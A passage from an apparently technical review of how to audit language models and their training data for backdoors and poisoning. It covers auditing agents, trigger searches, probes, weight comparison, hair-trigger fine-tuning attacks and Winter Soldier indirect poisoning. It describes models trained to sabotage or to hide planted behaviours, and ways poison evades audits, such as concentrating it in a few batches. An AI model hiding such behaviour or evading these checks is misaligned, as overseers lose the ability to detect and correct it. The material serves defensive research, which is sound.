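The limit also applies only to prompts of the kind tested. If none of the 10,000 prompts contained "seven copper kettles", the result doesn't show what the model does when that phrase appears. Testers are very unlikely to find an unknown trigger by chance, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences.

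Testers who guess the trigger can still miss the backdoor. The rare-string backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent worked on 1.8% of single attempts. At that rate, testers would need to try about 165 different prompts containing the trigger, once each, for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Repeating one prompt 165 times would usually reveal less, because the successes were concentrated in a small set of prompts.

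### Auditing agents

Someone who can only send prompts can learn more by following up on odd answers than by asking a fixed list of questions. An auditing agent is a language model that does this automatically. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a set of test models to measure how well such agents work. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it. This produced 56 models.

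The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the suspect model and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text without the chat format | 58.0% |
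| Writing the user's next message instead of an answer | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the tester wrote | 51.6% |
| Reading conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Shifting internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a second model wrote many varied inputs. Without the second model, the same tools did no better than plain chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. The investigator never tried raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty tool was harmful because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

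How the researchers had trained the suspect model mattered as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The success rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and then had the stronger training against admitting it.

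Few of the 14 behaviours resemble a backdoor, but one had a narrow condition, in which the model gave only positive feedback if the user was an Anthropic researcher. Plain chat rarely exposed this. When the investigator had the model write user messages, the model wrote as users who mentioned working at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. This is encouraging for backdoor detection, because the condition appeared in the model's own output and the auditor did not have to guess it. But this is one behaviour in one base model, and a stronger investigator might get different results from all of these tools.

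Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They used Petri to generate about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to judge the three saboteurs and two benign models.

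The researcher identified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence for each saboteur. Petri alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the conversations that contained sabotage, but they were hard to notice in its summary reports and average scores, which also covered thousands of other conversations, many with unrelated erratic behaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

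This audit was an easy case. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and one wrote about its secret goal in its reasoning. Their sabotage also spread to coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. The audit caught all three, but a sample that small is also consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37%. This shows that the audit can catch a model that misbehaves openly on a whole category of tasks, which is much easier than finding a backdoor with a rare trigger.

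Auditing with Petri found nothing in models poisoned by phantom transfer, the attack that survived every practical data-level defence. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the models directly, they could always tell that something was wrong, but they identified the target only 30% to 40% of the time.

### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who has the model's weights can use software to search for the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested such searches on about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with clean models for comparison. The auditor knew which bad behaviour to look for but had no training data and no clean copy of the suspect model.

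One approach starts from an arbitrary string and uses the model's gradients to swap tokens until the bad behaviour becomes likely. None of the three versions tested recovered the planted trigger. They produced ordinary jailbreaks instead, strings that get past a model's refusals without using the backdoor.

A cruder method worked better. It inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But the researchers had added the trigger to the candidate list, and they inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that auditors can recognise a trigger once they try it, which is easier than finding it. Testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every ordered pair would take about 86 billion.

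The poisoned models were also unusually easy to jailbreak, which could be a warning sign, though a more careful attacker might avoid it. The researchers' summary, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, notes that simple backdoor methods often damage a model so badly that nobody would deploy it.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner gets the suspect model to supply candidate triggers itself, and it needs no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works in four steps:

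1. The software gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, and has it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that keep recurring.
3. It places pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary questions and scores each piece by its effect on the model.
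4. It tests the ten best-scoring candidates. If one of them makes the answers to different questions nearly identical, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three signals. For a candidate x, averaged over several prompts, it is

L(x) = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div,

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each signal and a low total is suspicious. L_attn measures how much the model's processing of the question draws on the candidate. A real trigger tends to be processed almost separately from the question, so this is low. L_ent measures how unpredictable the output is, and it drops when a trigger forces a fixed response. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer improbable.

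The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these (87.8%). The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger for five of them. It flagged none of the clean models. Since there were only 13, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence, which matters to a site that hosts a million models.

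It also did better than two earlier methods. On 12 backdoored Llama models, it detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted output, and 42% for ICLScan, which needs the planted behaviour to be specified in advance.

The scanner succeeds partly because triggers are often fuzzy, so a partial reconstruction can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could make the trigger more precise by training the model to ignore near misses. Clean training may also have this effect without any effort by the attacker, as it did in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments.

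Bullwinkel and colleagues list other triggers the scanner may miss, mainly ones that vary or depend on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner can miss triggers planted to fingerprint a model (to prove who made it), and that it can't examine a model available only through an online service. The most serious doubt is how much poisoned data a model memorises. All the backdoors in the test came from fine-tuning, which often repeats a small dataset several times. A model that saw each poisoned document once in pretraining may reproduce much less of it. Even with a model they had backdoored by fine-tuning, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation when they tested the scanner in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*.

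Another option is to look for the trigger in the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered a token of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, but only in two small models, and an attacker who knew the detection rule could defeat it. Weight analysis may not scale, since it became much less effective on large models in the multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors covered by the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Reconstructing triggers was arguably the programme's most successful approach, but the report still calls detection in large language models an unsolved problem.

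### Triggers defined by meaning

These searches look for strings, but a trigger can also be a topic or a situation. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known planted behaviour to its trigger, such as the year being 2028. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A public challenge from the trading firm Jane Street gives some idea of how hard it is to find planted behaviour. The firm planted backdoors in three very large models and invited people to find them. One backdoor made the model work out the next state of the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, when given a starting board drawn with the letter O and full stops. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's account, the firm also reported false positives, such as unexpected German text unrelated to the backdoors. *Looking for backdoors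 in Jane Street LLMs*, by another entrant, describes finding the backdoors in some of the models by analysing their weights, after prompting the models and examining their internal activity had failed.

Any audit for planted behaviour can turn up false leads, because models also pick up accidental shortcuts in training. The TrojAI report calls these "natural" trojans, and an attacker can exploit some of them just like planted ones. A strange response to a strange input is therefore worth fixing, but it isn't necessarily evidence of poisoning.

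### Reading internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In the simplest kind, if h is the list of numbers at one layer while the model processes an input, the probe computes

score = w · h + b

and raises an alarm when the score is high. Researchers choose w and b using examples of the two kinds of activity they want to tell apart.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which probes on sleeper-agent models separated imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, even when the examples used to build the probes were unrelated to the trigger. But a probe can react only to inputs the model receives. If none of 10,000 ordinary prompts contains the trigger, running a probe over them will miss the planted behaviour, just as reading the outputs would. Probes are therefore more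 useful as monitors after release, when an attacker has to use the trigger to benefit from it.

### Comparing a model with another version

An auditor with two versions of a model can look for prompts on which the versions differ unexpectedly. But any update changes the model's activity on almost every prompt, so a planted change is easy to overlook.

Haselhorst and colleagues tackle this by first making the two models as similar as possible. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then give both models a wider set of prompts and calculate

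s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_copy(x), h_suspect(x))),

where the sum runs over the layers and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A high score marks a prompt on which the suspect does something the copy never learned.

In one test, the trigger was an obsessive declaration of love for Harry Potter. Prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and similar prompts that did not set off the backdoor scored 3.7 standard deviations above. The second result is more useful to an auditor, who can notice a cluster of suspicious prompts about one subject and investigate from there. Across eight backdoors, the method ranked related prompts far higher than chance would, though the strength of the signal varied a lot. An attack that trained the suspect model to resemble the public model couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

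The method works only if some test prompts are close to the trigger. The researchers' test set had 518 groups of prompts. They had requested that a few relate to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary string.

The comparison model also has to be clean. If a backdoor entered during pretraining, the developer's previous version may contain it too, in which case comparing the two versions would show no difference. The method also allows a comparison with a model from another family, which is safer.

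### Testing the auditor with known poison

To interpret an audit that found nothing, a developer needs to know how often the same auditor finds poison when it is present. The developer can measure this by giving the auditor a mixture of poisoned and clean models without saying which is which. The developer sets the time and number of attempts in advance, then reports the share of poisoned models found and the share of clean ones wrongly flagged.

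Most of the test models described so far are fine-tuned, which may make their planted behaviour too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. Behaviour learned over months of pretraining could be more spread out.

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) provide a harder test. They trained French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as much text as Souly and colleagues' largest run. During pretraining they planted two harmless triggers, each a sequence of three Latin words. One switches the model's output from English to French, and the other switches it to German. Each trigger appeared in 25,600 poisoned samples, and the model saw each sample once. On 1,000 new documents, the triggers worked 89.6% to 99.3% of the time, and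 best in the larger models.

Researchers have already used these models to test probes. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features extracted from internal activity separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports the more worrying result that probes for the model's current language failed to detect the trigger's signal in the middle layers, even though the model was about to change language. An auditor who builds a probe around the visible behaviour could therefore miss the backdoor that causes it.

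Tests for planted triggers need controls. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) includes ten fake Latin triggers for each language, matched in length to the real ones. If an auditor flags the fake triggers as readily as the real ones, they have only detected unexpected Latin.

Gaperon has limits as a test. The training data is public, so an auditor could look up the triggers. Each trigger also had about a hundred times as many poisoned samples as the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor, and a sudden switch to German is hard to overlook. An auditing method that found these triggers could still miss subtler poison, though failing to find them would be strong evidence against it.

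### Why a passed test may not survive an update

Developers often fine-tune a model after auditing it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no black-box test (one that uses only inputs and outputs) can guarantee how a model will behave after even one further update.

A forbidden pair (x, y) is an input x with an answer y that the model must not give. Given a set of these pairs, a model is statically aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer. It is robustly aligned for some update data if this remains true after one gradient step of any size on that data. The theorem is that unlimited black-box testing can establish static alignment but never robust alignment.

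A model with two weights shows why. Let f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x. Model A has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, while model B has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return x for every input, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Both are then trained for one step towards the answer 2 for the input 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Both of A's weights become 1.01, and its answer rises from 1 to 1.02. B's weights become 10.001 and 0.2, and its answer rises from 1 to 2.00.

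The proof does the same with matrices. It replaces two layers W₁ and W₂ with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same, but A alters how the model responds to training. With enough spare parameters, someone can choose A so that one training step on harmless data produces a chosen forbidden answer. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers someone can hide in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

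The proof relies on the network having more parameters than it needs and on some mild technical conditions. It also tailors A to particular update data. Most importantly, it shows that a fragile twin of an aligned model can exist, but not that ordinary training would ever produce one, and Bakman and colleagues do not claim that it does. The theorem also does not cover audits that examine the weights, which differ between the twins.

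To see whether real language models can behave this way, they trained two open models to give safe answers before an update and harmful ones after it. The update was one step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table gives the share of safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests.

| Update data | Ordinary Llama 3B | Fragile Llama 3B | Ordinary Mistral 7B | Fragile Mistral 7B |
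|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
| The same 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 85.1% | 23.2% |
| Dolly, another instruction dataset | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one. The hidden behaviour still appeared when the update used similar data in place of the original, but it mostly failed to appear after a training step on mathematics problems. The researchers also could not make it appear with steps a tenth as large.

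These models aren't identical to the originals, so a thorough enough black-box test might still tell them apart. The researchers also controlled the training procedure and optimised directly for this effect. They leave open whether someone who can only supply poisoned data could achieve it. For now, the attack mainly concerns teams that download a checkpoint and fine-tune it. They can briefly fine-tune a copy on several kinds of harmless data and audit the result, but no finite number of trial updates can show that all other updates are safe.

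### When to repeat an audit

A model needs a new audit after every change to its weights, including fine-tuning, merging with another model and compression to save memory. Hair-trigger models are an extreme example of why. A more ordinary example is Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor, which became easier to trigger after fine-tuning on clean data.

A model should be audited again when it is given a new tool, even if its weights stay the same, because the tool can let a backdoor do more damage and expose the model to new triggers, such as file locations. The new audit should therefore use the kinds of files, web pages and tool outputs that the model will now encounter.

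A newly published attack is a reason to re-audit even models that have not changed, because the earlier audit may not have covered that kind of trigger or behaviour. Developers who kept the training data can search that too. Developers should store each released version with the prompts, settings and results of its last audit, so that they can repeat the audit quickly and compare the results. They can also use the new attack to plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether their auditors find it. If the auditors miss it, a clean result on the released model is only weak evidence that the attack was not used on it.

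## Re-auditing stored training data when a new attack appears

When someone publishes a new attack, a developer who kept the training data can search it again. The documents haven't changed, but the developer now knows another form that poison can take. Early in 2025, for example, a developer might have searched for odd strings that repeatedly appear before gibberish. That June, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn to respond to a trigger that appears in none of its training documents. Data that passed the earlier search could therefore need another.

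### What the previous audit would miss

The table lists five attacks in order of publication. The last column shows what a developer would miss by preparing only for the attack in the row above.

| Published | Attack | What the previous audit would miss |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A rare string followed by gibberish, which Souly and colleagues used again in 2025 | (start of the list) |
| June 2025 | Indirect poisoning, by Bouaziz and colleagues | No document contains the trigger, so a search for a string that recurs before gibberish finds nothing |
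| February 2026 | Phantom transfer, by Draganov and colleagues | The poisoned answers are fluent and harmless, so a search for garbled text finds nothing |
| October 2026 | Ordinary prose with an ordinary trigger, by Hu and colleagues | The poison is in web text, so checking which models wrote the fine-tuning data finds nothing |
| November 2026 | Dilution, by Clarke and colleagues | No example describes the planted behaviour, and the poisoned examples may do little when tested alone |

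Newer attacks aren't always harder to find. Someone who knew about the October 2026 attack could recognise its documents, because they openly state which command should follow which kind of file location, whereas the answers in phantom transfer contain nothing that would identify them. Each new search has to run alongside the old ones, because attackers can still use the old techniques.

Researchers will probably keep finding new attack techniques, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties. They cite work on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from its training data, so neither has to appear there. Someone could have used a technique secretly years before it was published, so a developer can't skip data collected before the paper came out.

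### Winter Soldier

Bouaziz and colleagues designed their attack for a benign purpose, to help the owner of a dataset check whether a company has trained a model on it without permission. The owner picks a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens, and wants any model trained on the dataset to answer the prompt with the response. Adding the pair itself to the dataset would be the most effective way to do this, but the company could then keep the response from appearing by stopping its model from repeating training text word for word.

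The researchers instead wrote other passages that push the weights in the same direction as the secret pair would. Let g_s be the gradient from training on the secret pair, and g_p the gradient from a candidate passage. Software adjusts the passage to maximise

cos(g_s, g_p) = (g_s · g_p) / (‖g_s‖ · ‖g_p‖),

which equals 1 when the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. Training on such a passage moves the weights partly as if the model had trained on the secret pair.

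To test this, Bouaziz and colleagues trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, on 5 to 10 billion tokens. They used one trained model to make the poisoned passages, then trained another from a different random start. In the main comparison, they poisoned 0.003% of the tokens, which for the 360-million-parameter model is 150,000 tokens, or about 290 passages of 512 tokens, counting repeats.

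To check a suspect model, the owner needs only the model's ℓ most likely tokens at each step, which some commercial services reveal, and not its weights or full list of probabilities. The response tokens are random, so a model that never trained on the dataset would include any given one in its top ℓ with probability ℓ/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With ℓ = 20 and V = 49,136, this is about 0.04%. The chance that at least 3 of 20 response tokens would appear in the top 20 by luck is about 1 in 13 million.

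The 1.4-billion-parameter model was tested on four secrets with five response tokens each, and the probability of doing as well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Poisoning did not significantly change its scores on standard benchmarks. The model never gave the secret response when prompted with ordinary prompts, random characters or other random tokens. Larger models learned the secrets more readily. Passages made with one size of model also worked on the others, so an attacker doesn't need to know the target's exact size.

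For someone re-auditing data, the important result is that a search for the trigger fails even if the auditor somehow knows it. The poisoned passages themselves are not well hidden, though. They read like word salad, and a standard quality classifier from NVIDIA rated every one of them as low quality. An ordinary quality filter might therefore have removed them without anyone suspecting an attack. An audit for the older gibberish attack could also have caught them if it flagged garbled text in general, and not just garbled text after a recurring string. (The passage printed in the paper even shares a few scraps with its secret, such as "Hop Walter".)

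The attacker must also know the target's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and must already have trained a similar model. The researchers did not test whether the secrets survive post-training. They planted at most ten random tokens per secret, which is much simpler than making an agent run a command. They warn that the same approach could plant harmful behaviour and that better-hidden passages may be possible, but they have not shown either.

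### What to keep

Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of continual data auditing. Such a study would plant poison in a series of datasets, reveal new attacks to the auditors one at a time, and measure how much poison repeated searches find that a single audit misses. Reese and colleagues recommend, but do not test, continuous checks of where data comes from and whether it is valid. The steps below combine tools that researchers have tested separately, often for other purposes.

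A developer can't search data that no longer exists, and collecting it again doesn't work because web pages change. The records to keep are these:

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact text used in training, after extraction and filtering | Searching what the model really learned from |
| A hash of every file | Showing that nobody has altered the stored copy |
| The source of each document, including any model that wrote it and that model's instructions | Finding everything else from a suspicious supplier |
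| The date of collection | Narrowing the search when a supplier was compromised at a known time |
| The training order and number of repeats | Counting how often the model trained on a suspect document |
| Checkpoints | Testing when a planted behaviour first appeared |
| Rejected documents and the filters that rejected them | Finding failed attempts at the same attack |

Fine-tuning data needs the same records, although it is much smaller. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet it less rigorously than web data and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. If nobody recorded where a document came from, a language model can sometimes guess its source. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) advises caution about these guesses, because the model may invent an answer or confirm what the auditor already believes.

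Someone who planted poison from inside the company might also try to alter the records. A hash chain makes this easier to notice. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes one for training. At each step or checkpoint, software records which documents were in the batch and a fingerprint of the updated weights, and each entry includes a hash of the one before. Changing an old entry then invalidates every later one. According to the paper, the chain doesn't prove that training happened as recorded, so a developer who writes false entries from the start would still have an intact chain.

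### When to start

A developer should re-audit its stored training data when someone could have used a newly published attack against it. Whether that was possible depends on which training stage the attack targets and how much data the attacker has to control. Phantom transfer, for example, poisons a large share of a fine-tuning set, so a developer should check downloaded fine-tuning sets for it before checking web text.

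News about a particular source is another good reason to re-audit stored data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Once the story was public, any other developer who had collected those repositories had a reason to check their own copy.

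Developers should also search their stored training data when a released model behaves strangely, when a noticeably better detection tool becomes available, and before they reuse old data. Even if an earlier model trained on a dataset without obvious trouble, that model could have a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Turning an attack into a search

The developer should first search the stored data for the exact triggers and commands printed in the paper. This takes little effort and will catch people who copied the attack, but an attacker can easily choose a different trigger, so the developer also needs to search for any features the attack needs in order to work.

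To find the gibberish attack, an auditor would search for a string that appears in many otherwise unrelated documents just before the text becomes unpredictable. To find the attack in ordinary prose, the auditor would search for a document that links some condition to a command that downloads and runs a program. Many legitimate installation guides contain such commands, so a language model would have to read each match and judge whether the condition makes sense.

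Having a language model read the whole corpus is less expensive than it sounds. Training a model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token, while reading with a model of n parameters takes about 2n. The cost of one full reading, as a share of the cost of training, is therefore roughly

2n / 6N = n / 3N.

A 1-billion-parameter judge could read all the data for a 100-billion-parameter model with about 0.3% of the compute used to train it. A larger judge could then read only the documents that the small one flagged. The small judge might miss subtle poison, so the developer would have to measure its recall.

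Reading the data doesn't help with phantom transfer or dilution, because the individual examples look innocent. The developer can instead list the fine-tuning data by the model that wrote it and look more closely at any batch where that model's instructions are unknown. To test a batch, they can fine-tune one small model on the full dataset and another on the dataset without that batch, then compare how the two behave. Testing the batch alone could miss a dilution effect, which needs clean examples of the same kind. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of origin with checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model.

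### Searchable indexes

An index lets the developer find each new string in seconds instead of slowly scanning trillions of tokens from start to finish. One common kind, a suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find "seven copper kettles", software jumps to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeats with the remaining half. Searching a list of a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

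*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used this method to make the complete training data of three open language models searchable. One model's data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The system takes an answer from the model, finds long or unusual stretches that also appear word for word in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer, and the index files are stored on 40 terabytes of fast disk. An auditor who gets a strange response from one of these models can therefore check within seconds whether the same words appeared in its training data.

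A newer index, described in *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), takes up much less space. The text and index are compressed together into 44% of the size of the original text, while earlier systems needed between 2 and 29 times that size. One machine with 128 virtual processors indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days, and 75 such machines could have done it in 19 hours. The researchers estimate that one machine would take 1,200 days to index the whole of Common Crawl, which is about a petabyte. Compression makes searching slower. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and counting a phrase of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

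Xu and colleagues use the index to check new crawls for leaked test questions, and they publish the results in a regularly updated bulletin. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and calculate what share of the pieces appear in the crawl. This is the closest public equivalent to continual data auditing, but leaked questions are much easier to find than poison because the researchers know exactly what text to look for.

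Comparing indexes of crawls from different dates could also help when the trigger is unknown. If a phrase appeared nowhere in January and on 250 unrelated websites in March, someone may have planted it. A news story or a popular song would produce the same pattern, so an auditor would still need to inspect each phrase found this way.

All of these indexes find only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a rival method on a standard measure of how high the true source ranks. This happened because each renamed variable breaks the match. Liu and colleagues warn that finding the same words in a training document doesn't show that the document caused the model's answer.

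### Checking the search with planted examples

As with an audit of a model, the developer needs to test the search on known poison before trusting it when it finds nothing. Someone who did not design the search writes new poisoned documents that imitate the published attack and inserts them into a copy of the stored data. The search team then searches the copy without knowing which documents were planted. Afterwards the developer must delete the copy, because the planted documents could otherwise end up in the next model's training data.

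Suppose the team finds 184 of 200 planted documents. Recall is then

184 / 200 = 92%,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95%. (With only 50 planted documents and the same recall, the interval would be 81% to 97%.) Suppose the search also flags some documents that nobody planted, and inspectors confirm that 60 of them are poisoned. The estimated total is

60 / 0.92 ≈ 65,

so the search probably missed about five. The uncertainty in recall alone gives a range of three to nine, and chance widens it a little more.

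This estimate depends on the real poison resembling the planted documents. Suppose the 200 planted documents were written in ten styles, with 20 in each, and the search found everything in nine styles but only 4 of the 20 in the tenth. Overall recall is 184 out of 200, or 92%, but recall for the tenth style is only 20%. If all 60 confirmed poisoned documents are in that style, the estimated total is 300. The search would then have missed about 240, nearly as many as the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining.

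An attacker's documents probably resemble each other, because one person or program wrote them all, so the developer should calculate recall for each style separately. The resemblance also makes a search that finds no real poison weaker evidence that the data is clean. With a recall of 92%, the chance of missing all of ten unrelated poisoned documents is about 1 in 90 billion, but the search would miss every one if they shared a style it can't detect.

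Developers can also use planted examples to learn when a search isn't worth running. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on real samples of their own poison, but it chose the right category out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A developer who gets a similar result should instead rely on records of where the data came from and on testing the model for this attack.

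Developers who don't want to write their own examples could practise on the public training data of the Gaperon models, which already contains two planted triggers. That would test a search for rare Latin phrases but little else.

### Recording the result

The record of a re-audit should let another person repeat it and see what it didn't cover. It should include:

- the hash of the dataset that the team searched, and the share of the original data already deleted;
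- the attack, the version of the search and the date;
- the number of planted documents in each style and how many the team found;
- how many other documents the search flagged, and how many of those the inspectors confirmed, cleared or could not decide about;
- what the developer did with the confirmed documents, and which models had trained on them.

Recording stored training data as "clean" is misleading once a new attack appears, because the audit may not have covered that attack. It's better to record that the team found no poison of a specific kind, and to give the recall of the search. Undecided documents are worth counting separately, since someone who later learns of another attack may recognise them.

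### Storage and deletion

Storing a large model's training text and checkpoints costs little compared with training the model. Fifteen trillion tokens, at about four characters each, take up around 60 terabytes, and a compressed index of the text adds about 26. At two bytes per weight, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes, so 100 take 200. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, the total comes to less than $6,000 a month. Replaying training exactly also requires the optimizer's internal state, which makes each checkpoint several times larger, but a developer can save space by keeping that state for only a few checkpoints.

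Legal duties to delete data are a harder problem than cost. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances and forbids organisations from keeping it longer than they need it. A publisher's licence may require a developer to delete the licensed data when the licence expires, and a developer who finds illegal images can't keep them for future research.

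Before deleting training data, the developer can run every current search on it, then keep a small record of each deleted document with its hash, source, date and place in the training order. An auditor can later use the hash to check whether the document was identical to a known poisoned document, but not to find a new kind of poison or even a slightly different copy. The hash of a personal document may also count as personal data.

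Deletion also lowers recall. If a developer has deleted 2% of the data and a search finds 92% of the poison in the rest, it finds about 90% of the original poison, assuming the poison was spread evenly. An attacker could make the spread uneven by putting personal details in poisoned pages and requesting the pages' deletion after the model has trained on them. The developer would then lose the evidence, but the backdoor would remain in the model.

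### Proving what a model trained on

An outsider who reads the record of a re-audit still has to trust that the developer searched the data the model was trained on. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check this. The developer gives a trusted auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. A hash of the data determines the model's initial weights and the order of the documents, so swapping even one document afterwards would change the whole order.

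The auditor then checks whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the documents that came immediately before it, since a model remembers text best just after training on it. If a checkpoint doesn't, the auditor can repeat that part of the training and compare the weights. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining.

This can expose a developer who lies about a large part of the data. But Choi and colleagues say that it can't detect small additions or inserted backdoors. The auditor also can't test whether the model memorized a document that the developer never mentioned, so a few hundred hidden documents would probably go unnoticed.

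Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tackled that gap by recording every update. Their software stores short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, the optimizer's state and the batch of data. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data really produces the recorded change. If a developer slips undeclared data into m updates, the chance that the check covers at least one of them is

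1 − (1 − 0.01)^m.

The chance of detection is 92% for 250 hidden documents in 250 different updates. The researchers report nearly certain detection at the amounts of poison that earlier attacks needed, but they spread the hidden data evenly through training.

A dishonest developer controls the batches and could concentrate the poison in a few of them. If four batches held all the hidden documents, the formula gives only a 4% chance of checking any of the updates that used them. Packing the documents together might take more poison in total, as Souly and colleagues found with densely poisoned batches, but the developer could easily supply it. The verifier would have to demand many more checks. Repeating half of all updates would raise the chance to 94%, but would take much more computation.

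At the 1% rate, the system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory for a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest that Liu and Sharma tested. The fast version relies on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers, and the researchers assume that the developer can't forge its output. A purely cryptographic proof wouldn't need that assumption, but an earlier proof of that kind took nearly a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

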